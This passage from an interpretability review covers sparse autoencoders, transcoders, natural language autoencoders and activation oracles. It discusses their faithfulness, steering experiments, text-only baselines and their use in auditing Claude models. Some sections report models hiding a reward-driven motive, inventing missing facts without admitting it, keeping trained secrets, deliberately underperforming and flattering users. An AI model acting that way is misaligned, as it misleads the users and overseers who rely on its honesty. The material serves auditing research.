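The KL term measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, and the coefficient a keeps the two terms the same size. This cut the extra prediction loss from substituting the reconstruction by 20% to 50%. Several other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little, so Karvonen suspects that ordinary SAEs share one error that is easy to correct.

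The combined loss reduced the disturbance but had mixed effects on other measures. For one common SAE design, it improved concept detection and fact editing but lowered the score for spurious correlation removal. The lower score matters little because Chanin later found that test unreliable. Lee and Heimersheim found that individual features of SAEs trained on predictions throughout had no more influence on the output than those of ordinary SAEs.

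Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can even improve the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions lower the prediction loss by about 0.2 nats, which raises the probability of the correct next token by about 22% on average. The improvement remained when the method chose which layer to use from the model's own top prediction, without access to the correct token. This may be a useful way to improve a model, but a faithful reconstruction would preserve the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. Low prediction loss is therefore an unreliable measure of faithfulness, and researchers should also check whether the predictions match the original model's.

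### The right output from a different mechanism

Even a substitute that gives exactly the right outputs may compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network simple enough to understand completely. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so each output depends only on the input at the same position. A transcoder trained on random inputs easily learned this position-by-position solution.

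Olah then made one input much more common than the rest. This input, p, was 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The faithful solution needs three active features to produce the output for p, one for each position. A transcoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning a single feature for the whole pattern:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. For the input p, the product p·x is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature contributes (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is the correct output. For an input whose only nonzero number is between −1 and 1, the feature stays at zero and the ordinary features produce the output. Both outputs are correct, but the original network has no feature for p.

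We can expose the difference by changing the first number of p from 1 to 0.8. The network returns 0.8, 1 and 1 in the first three positions. If the ordinary features remain inactive, the transcoder returns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, because weakening its single feature lowers all three outputs. Someone who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the network's second and third outputs.

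The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when we nudge each input, captures this. For the first three positions, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorised feature's Jacobian has 1s everywhere. Olah added a penalty for the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in this example. The method estimates this sum by nudging all the inputs at once in random directions, which takes much less computation. With the penalty, the transcoder no longer memorised p, although some of its other features remained slightly distorted.

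Olah describes these results as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in them. A transcoder for a real model is also more constrained than the example may suggest, because it has to match the original after every step it replaces. Training favours memorising a pattern only when the pattern is common and sparsity is strongly rewarded. But ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, and researchers train transcoders to be sparse, so both conditions could easily arise in practice.

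Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found signs of the problem in transcoders for open language models. Some transcoder features closely matched a single neuron (one of the numbers inside an MLP block). These features accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. The other features agreed poorly and varied more between training runs. Olah argues that superposition would blur a real model's Jacobian, so we should expect some disagreement even from good features. But the variation between runs makes it less likely that blurring is the whole explanation.

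Training a tool to imitate an MLP block's computation can still work better than training it to reconstruct the block's output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that researchers know exactly which vectors its MLP blocks add together. In this model, the vectors learned by a transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input, were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than the vectors learned by an SAE trained on the same blocks' outputs.

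A substitute that uses a different mechanism may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) searched for small wording changes that would alter which SAE and transcoder features activated in five open models. In one example, the original sentence activated features for growing a pathogen, while a version with synonyms activated features for workplace culture. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, between 11 and 18 of the 20 strongest features remained in the top 20, on average across layers. After a full paraphrase, between 5 and 14 remained.

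These are the worst cases that a deliberate search could find, and the model itself may respond differently to the new wording. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated how far a substitute could differ from the part it replaces across a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. The possible differences were substantial and grew in later layers of GPT-2. Training an SAE to stay accurate across the neighbourhood reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%, but they could prove for only two or three of its top 20 features that the feature would survive every change.

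### Steering with edited explanations

An NLA makes a different intervention possible, because its reconstructor turns any text into an activation. Researchers can change a claim in an explanation, reconstruct both versions, and use the difference to steer the model:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation h. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 5.

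Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a carrot, which Opus 4.6 normally completes with "rabbit". They took the explanation of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then added the resulting vector at that one token. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". They report a success rate of roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

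They also tried replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the model's plan for the rhyme.

The intervention failed on Opus 4.6. If the plan to write "rabbit" existed only in that activation, replacing the activation should have disrupted the plan, even if the new version didn't make the model write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

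Steering may have succeeded because the edit was larger than the difference between the two reconstructions. If they were 20 degrees apart, their difference would be only 0.35 times as long as the activation, so a strength of 0.5 would exaggerate it. In that case, the experiment shows that a "mouse" vector can change the rhyme. This is weaker evidence than showing that the model's own "rabbit" vector at this layer determined the rhyme.

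The vector might also just make the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contains it. A second experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always produced an even number and never mentioned the reward, although its NLA explanations did.

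The researchers edited these explanations to say that even numbers were penalised. They averaged the difference vector over five explanations and added it only at the last token of the code that defined the reward. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random control vector, and it always gave a number. The edit did not add the word "odd" or any particular number, so the effect is harder to explain as a push towards a word in the new text.

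Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's latent belief about its situation, which came before its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the steered state affects the choice, but think the evidence supports a weaker reading. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had been told in its prompt that even numbers were penalised. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards some kind of output, and steering could affect each of these in the same way.

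The weaker reading fits the experiment better. The steering tests the vector that the reconstructor produces for the new claim, but the paper's conclusion is about the original claim. A reconstructor that is good at turning text into vectors could steer the model even if the verbalizer's original sentence were a guess. Suppose an explanation wrongly says that the user is a nurse, and we change "nurse" to "pilot". The difference vector might well make the model talk about aircraft, even though the original claim was false.

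A stronger test would apply the same edit where the model has no reason to represent a reward. If the vector worked equally well there, its success would be little evidence of what the original activation contained. Lindsey and colleagues made a similar check in their couplet experiment. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", trying this at different tokens in turn, and the rhyme changed only when they made the edit at the line break. This ties the effect to a particular place in the model's computation, whereas a vector that influenced the output regardless of context would have worked at other tokens too.

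The reward experiment is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, alter how often Opus 4.6 chooses even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setup on the public version of the model. The experiment usefully shows that editing an explanation can change behaviour in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence about the model's beliefs.

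### Readable features and useful features

Steering also lets researchers compare what an SAE feature appears to mean with what it does. A feature's name normally comes from the inputs that activate it, and a feature that is easy to name may have no effect on the output.

Lee and Heimersheim measured how SAE features affect GPT-2's predictions by adding the directions of inactive features to its activations. Every kind of SAE they tested had features that influenced predictions more than evenly spread random noise did. Results against their more realistic baseline varied by SAE. Features from SAEs with fewer active entries had more influence, and features from some of the others had less than the baseline.

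In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues studied whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability with the usual naming test.

To measure steering, they amplified features while the model followed ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the result from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean:

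score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but if any of the three is zero, the score is zero. A feature that turns every answer into repetitions of "cake" therefore scores zero.

Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and steering using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair appears in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. They found a τ of 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features.

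One possible reason is that most features have little effect on the output, however readable they are. Wang and colleagues amplified each feature and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Most features changed it very little. Selecting the features with large effects raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for the smaller Gemma model, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen, and from 0.142 to 0.289 for the larger Gemma model.

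After this selection, Kendall's τ fell to 0.082, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So when only the features best suited to steering are considered, an SAE's interpretability barely predicts how well it steers.

The model may still use interpretable features despite this result. Steering pushes a feature well beyond its usual strength and requires the output to remain fluent, so a feature could play a real part in the model's computation and still steer the output poorly. Each SAE also had its own set of 100 concepts, some of which may have been easier to express than others. The selected scores were still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The study's clearest lesson is that the naming score, which measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, should not replace a test of the feature's effects.

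### Studying the model's own neurons

One way to avoid the problems of learned substitutes such as SAEs and transcoders is to study the network's own parts. Researchers had largely given up on this because individual neurons often responded to several unrelated things. But an MLP block applies a nonlinear operation to each of its neurons separately, which is a reason to treat them as units of computation that doesn't apply to the numbers in the residual stream.

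In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published new evidence for this approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of its performance depends on the strongest 7.8% of activations. If the original loss were 2 nats, the increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 5.6% on average.

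They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.

Another test connects the descriptions to what the model uses. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a language model had simulated from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair. A description of something merely correlated with the neuron's activity could still do fairly well, but only if it predicted the activity at the tokens where the neuron matters. The usual naming test for SAE features does not require this.

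In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the best-known evidence for superposition. In one image network, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but re-examination showed that no later neuron used that combination.

On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated text started with one meaning and expanded from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

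He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single role. The 95% accuracy figure also comes from an easy comparison. A description such as "places in Colorado" easily separates a Colorado travel guide from random text, but might fail on a guide to Utah. Some neurons have several roles, and the descriptions work best for strong activations.

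In independent work, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B and compared the result with transcoders. At first the neurons did worse on both reconstruction and prediction. After they trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, even though the reconstruction was still much less accurate. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model predicts. However, the neurons did better than transcoders on prediction only with the help of the trained map.

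Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but less so over their full range. Neurons were also worse at representing specific word pairs. For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature's strongest example contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. Features that matched single neurons were common in the later half of the network and rare in the earliest layers, where transcoders may still offer an advantage.

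Switching off a neuron changes part of the model itself, so the test doesn't depend on whether a substitute has the same mechanism. The description of the neuron can still be wrong, and it covers only one small step of the model's computation. Finding out what a whole activation contains would require combining the descriptions of all the neurons that contributed to it and accounting for what the attention blocks added.

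## Comparisons with reading the text and with label-trained explainers

Anyone who can inspect a model's activations can usually also read the text the model was processing. If the text alone would have answered their question, they gain nothing from an explanation of the activations, even an accurate one. Researchers can check this with a text-only baseline. They put the same question to a reader who has the text but no explanation, and compare that reader's score with the score of a reader who has the explanation.

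A high score is hard to interpret without a baseline from a language model that reads the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track NLA training. They use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another, so the rising scores aren't evidence that an NLA is needed to get the answers.

A model computes its activations from the text and its own weights. Anything an activation adds to the text must therefore come from the weights. This could be a fact the model learned in training, a step it has already worked out or a habit it doesn't reveal. But the verbalizer is also a language model, and it can add knowledge from its own weights to an explanation.

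### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model with no special training. It tries each of the model's layers in turn and is scored as correct if any output contains the right answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the input tokens into a model fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions and answers.

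The questions covered six topics, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. For the baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over the six topics.

| Target model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline. Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's success. They trained models on 8.8 million passages to rebuild an input from its layer-15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. When the rebuilding model had every token's activations, the average accuracy was again 0.64.

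A single activation preserved less of the text. The best average from an input rebuilt from one activation was about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, and with one attempt from the same layer it averaged about 0.1.

The experiment shows that LIT's scores would be much the same if it rebuilt the text internally, though not that it does so. These questions therefore can't be used to distinguish a method that reads the target model's knowledge from one that reads the input and answers for itself.

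### Whose knowledge an explanation contains

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people to separate its knowledge from the verbalizer's. The verbalizer had not seen the biographies, so it could get the facts in them only from the activations.

In the first version, the facts fit the people's names, and LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original facts more closely than the shuffled ones, even though the target model had learned the shuffled ones. In the last version, both the people and their attributes were fantastical, and neither method got any attribute right.

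In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the fantastical facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A verbalizer that only translated activations should then score zero. LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. The answers came from the verbalizer's own weights, whether it recalled each person or guessed from the attributes it had learned.

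Another possible cause of some of the failures is that the activations may not have held these facts in an easily readable form, in which case no verbalizer could have reported them reliably. In a related test with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a linear probe on the target model's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and their results only partly apply to them. An NLA normally receives one activation, which makes the text harder to recover, and it is given no question that it could answer from general knowledge. But its training does reward recovering the text, since Bazzani and Mossing found that even the last twelve tokens of the input are enough to reconstruct the activation fairly well.

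The concern about the verbalizer's own knowledge applies more directly, because an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and so has nearly all of its knowledge. If an activation encodes "Lyon" and the explanation mentions France, the connection could have come from either model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation. They speculate that it does so less than a model with the full text would, because a single activation provides less information to infer from.

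### Claims that the text already settles

Denamganaï states that having the activations as well as the transcript can help only with claims that the transcript does not settle. A source of information settles a claim if the claim is true in every run of a model that could have produced that information.

In the example of the broken lamp, the transcript shows whether the customer asked for a refund, but not whether the model had worked out the amount before it began to reply. Someone who has only the activations may be worse at telling whether the customer asked for a refund than someone who has the transcript, since activations don't preserve every detail of the text.

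Denamganaï also distinguishes identification from discrimination. An explanation identifies an activation if it fits that activation better than it fits other activations, and it discriminates if it helps a reader choose a true claim about the activation over a similar false one. NLA training compares a reconstruction with one activation and never compares rival claims, so it directly rewards only identification.

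This fits the earlier finding that the reconstructor could always distinguish the right explanation from those of other conversations, but could barely, if at all, distinguish it from a copy with one false claim. A private code doesn't seem to be the reason, since rewording an explanation without changing its meaning did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with an explanation of another conversation.

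However, each false claim in this test mentioned something absent from the conversation. A person with the transcript could in principle have rejected all of them, although Denamganaï did not run that comparison. The test therefore measures performance on claims that people can check without an NLA. Performance on claims about a model's plans or intentions could be better or worse.

### Knowledge the model does not report

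Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model picks up from a text but can't or won't state when asked. They chose three attributes that should help a model predict the next word, but that a chatbot probably has little training in reporting: a blogger's age group, when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

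Qwen3-8B answered 32 differently worded questions about each attribute, first with the document and then with NLA explanations of activations from four to eight places in it. It was more accurate with the explanations under almost every wording, so a badly worded question is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy with the document.

The improvement shows that the explanations provided something Qwen could not easily use when reading the document, but it may not all have come from the activations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for the NLA's warm start, so the verbalizer had learned from a stronger model how to describe texts. Qwen also received eight explanations for each place, or 32 to 64 per document. A stricter baseline would train Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text itself, then let it answer from the same number of them.

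The value of such explanations also depends on whether a more capable model could read the document. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen given the same text. An auditor with access to Opus would therefore have less reason to use an NLA to find out what information Qwen has about an author. Bazzani and Mossing warn that these tests won't carry over to models as capable as Opus, which can report the attributes when asked. But auditors studying the most capable model available have no stronger model to read the text for them, and an NLA might be more useful to them if it found information that the model couldn't report.

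In another test, they gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and kept those in which it reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. Some NLA explanations of the invented passages referred to "mock license records" or fake audit results. Explanations of honest transcripts were judged to indicate fabrication only about 1% of the time. A careful reader of the transcript might also notice that the tool had failed, so this test too needs a text-only baseline before it can show an advantage for NLAs.

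### Words that never appear in the text

Models trained to keep a secret word are a cleaner test, because the word is in the weights, not the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment with four open models, each fine-tuned into three versions with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". These versions hinted at their words but never said them. The researchers applied the NLAs that Anthropic had released for the original models, without further training, and the explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

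A verbalizer might have guessed the word from hints in the model's replies, so the researchers looked separately at the positions before the reply, where all three versions of a model had read the same text. There, the explanations named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have named each word equally often for every version, so the difference must have come from the activations.

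Blasi Núñez and colleagues removed most of what the text contributes by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, subtracting one activation from the other, and having the NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the 20 versions of each model they studied. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word without asking the model anything.

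Another experiment tested the NLA on vectors that no text had produced. Each vector combined activations for three words, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". For activations taken at the word's own position, 80% to 87% of explanations named the fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbalizer could not have found the fourth word by recovering the input text, because no single text had produced the vector. It might still have completed some of the analogies itself from the first three words, as people do.

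Label-trained explainers can also reveal secret words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles on models with 20 different secret words. The oracles were not given the target model's text, and apart from the activations, their input was the same for every word. Without activations, they could have been right at most one time in twenty, and all four did better.

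These experiments show that explainers can report something that isn't in the text, but not how well they work on a model's ordinary behaviour. Fine-tuning a model to keep one secret leaves an unusual concept in its activations, which an auditor can find by looking for themes unrelated to the conversation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Their NLAs detected this better than a baseline without access to the activations, but not as well as the best methods designed for comparing two models.

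### Predicting what the model would do otherwise

An auditor often wants to know why a model behaved as it did. One testable version of this question is what the model would have done if its input had been different. The text doesn't state the answer, but researchers can find it by changing the input and running the model again.

Bazzani and Mossing did this with misleading hints. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, but in the last it marked a wrong one. If Qwen chose the marked option, it might have followed the square or might have made the same mistake without the square. They removed the square to find out which, and collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

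Opus 4.8 then read an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced the answer. To calibrate its estimates, it also saw 48 explanations from other cases, along with their outcomes. As noted earlier, these hint scores levelled off early in training. The improved versions of the NLA did not raise them either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of questions, but they tested whether explanations showed that the square marked correct or incorrect answers. That is a fact about the text, so passing their test doesn't show that an explanation can reveal whether the model relied on the square.

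The most extensive test of this kind is in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with the original work on activation oracles. The test started from real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent looked for surprising behaviour in a target model's responses, edited the prompt in various ways, and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new responses to each version.

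For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that contained a function for choosing random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The input names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, since the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

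From these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues made 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each claim was that a particular edit would change the frequency of a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas the agent had chosen to test.

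Another model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
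|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any model's predictions, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and token positions, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, and, for short transcripts, supplied the NLA's explanation of every token. None of these changes helped, and the results were similar with Qwen3-8B as the target model.

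The explanations influenced the predictions. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so overall accuracy fell from about 73% to 72%.

Individual cases from earlier runs show how an explanation can help or mislead. Gemma wrongly described an odd expression in some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The NLA's explanations repeated the idea of preventing optimisation but never mentioned decompiled code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised a link between the expression and the wrong answer. Opus revised its diagnosis accordingly. The new diagnosis was correct, since Gemma gave the same answer when shown only the expression.

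In a less successful case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name occurred only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, Opus correctly predicted, with a probability of 0.56, that changing this default would change the behaviour. But the NLA's explanations described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one. After reading them, Opus lowered its estimate to 0.32 and got the answer wrong.

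Karvonen and colleagues also found that, in 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA explanations that Opus requested stated the causal link in only three (0.6%). Explaining every token raised this to only 1.2%. Vaguer clues in favour of a link appeared in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they were some evidence. But adding these clues to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, because they mostly repeated what Opus could already see.

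One possible reason is that an activation encodes the model's state on one input, while a claim about an edit concerns its state on another. Gemma's activations may encode both "max" and the wrong range without encoding that one led to the other. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about such links, which would also explain why their hint scores stopped improving. Karvonen and colleagues do not settle whether the activations lack this information or the tools fail to find it.

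In this test, the predicting model could only read activations, not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to steering with edited explanations. The researchers also chose behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, but auditors most want these tools for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle. The failure is still a reason for caution in those harder cases, where nobody can check whether an explanation is misleading.

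Karvonen and colleagues also question how much auditors need NLAs to suggest hypotheses. They took four case studies from the original NLA paper and described each behaviour to older Claude models without mentioning its cause. The models then listed their five best guesses. In every case, including the one where a Claude model answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

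This is a serious objection, but evidence that favours one guess is more useful than a list of guesses. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes, and may have unintentionally included helpful details. An NLA can also draw attention to a behaviour that nobody has noticed, and so nobody could describe to another model.

### NLAs and activation oracles compared

In the test with edited prompts, activation oracles did about as well as NLAs with two of the three predicting models and much better with Gemini, although neither tool was useful. The secret-word figures are harder to compare because the oracles were asked about the word, while the NLAs mentioned it unprompted, and the experiments used different models.

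Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by using both kinds of training on Opus 4.6. They fine-tuned verbalizers from four stages of NLA training to answer questions, using the LatentQA data. They trained a second group of Opus copies to predict between 1 and 50 of the tokens before an activation, then gave them the same question training. A third group received only the question training.

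Every oracle initialized from an NLA did better than those trained only to answer questions, so NLA training helps with question answering. But more reconstruction training did not reliably improve the oracle, and one initialized from the warm start sometimes beat those initialized from later stages. Oracles initialized from text-prediction training were often as good, and they were simpler and took less compute to train.

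Heavy training on text prediction had a drawback, because after two or three million examples the oracles ignored the question in one of the tests and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still conclude that starting from an NLA is not currently the most practical way to make a good oracle.

All of these oracles were sensitive to wording, and rephrasing a question could raise or lower a score by ten percentage points. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results in a test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming. The oracles could also be confidently wrong. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about a memorable brand name, which was unrelated to the conversation.

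Part of the problem with yes-or-no questions comes from how researchers score them. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 when it is the right answer and 0.1 when it isn't. The oracle will always answer "No", so it will be right only half the time on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Researchers can recover this information by using the probabilities instead of the answers, but this is harder to do with an NLA's free text.

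Oracles can also do better than a reader of the text. Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given only the last activation, an oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10, which was higher than Qwen's own score with the full text. That is still low, but the result suggests that oracles may be most useful for open questions whose answers are spread over many tokens.

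More labelled training can have unwanted effects. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, and these consistently did no better than simple linear probes. A probe is therefore the better choice for a single property with good labels. An oracle is more convenient when an auditor has many questions or can't express them as labels. An NLA is useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask, or worries that a question would suggest its own answer.

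Labels can also come from experiments on the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own responses, using about 37,000 claims with measured outcomes. It became nearly as good as Opus 4.8. But Llama-3.1-8B did just as well when trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, so Qwen did not seem to benefit from access to its own internal states. The training taught both models how Qwen tends to behave, which is useful for prediction but doesn't explain any particular activation.

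Bauer and colleagues expect NLAs to become a better first stage for training oracles than text prediction. They suggest generating many explanations of the same activation, then writing questions and answers from the topics that most of them mention. This would base the labels on the activation instead of the text and filter out claims that appear only by chance. However, an oracle trained on those answers would still learn to repeat the mistakes that a verbalizer makes every time.

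## Audits of production models and deliberately misaligned models

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, its researchers audit it by looking for unwanted behaviour and trying to find the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and published several of the investigations. Unlike in experiments where researchers train a model to keep a secret word, nobody knew the right answers in advance. The auditors used the NLAs' explanations to form hypotheses and then tested them by other means, so each case is only as convincing as those tests.

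### English prompts and Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a user's message mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

The word "vodka" did not seem to be what made the model reply in Russian, though it was the obvious candidate. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the explanations, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

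The researchers then searched the explanations of five transcripts for language names. The model had switched to a different language in each: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations named the right language well before the model switched to it and almost never named any other foreign language. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not produce this pattern.

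The references were so persistent, and so often came before any plausible cue, that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone translates only the user's half of a Russian conversation into English, a model trained on the result learns to answer English prompts in Russian. It does better in training if it can detect traces of Russian in the translated prompt. The researchers later found training examples with this fault.

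This is good evidence that the NLA pointed to the right cause, but weaker evidence that the model had a belief about the user. The faulty examples could have taught the model to link slightly unnatural English directly to a Russian reply, in which case the activations might encode only the language of the coming reply. An explanation that mentioned Russian would fit either account. All five transcripts also ended in a switch, so they can't show how often similar explanations appear when the model answers in English.

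The verbalizer may also have contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their Claude NLAs from early versions of the models, and a verbalizer trained on the same faulty examples might itself associate such prompts with Russian. This would matter little to an auditor looking for the fault, because the association would still come from the faulty data.

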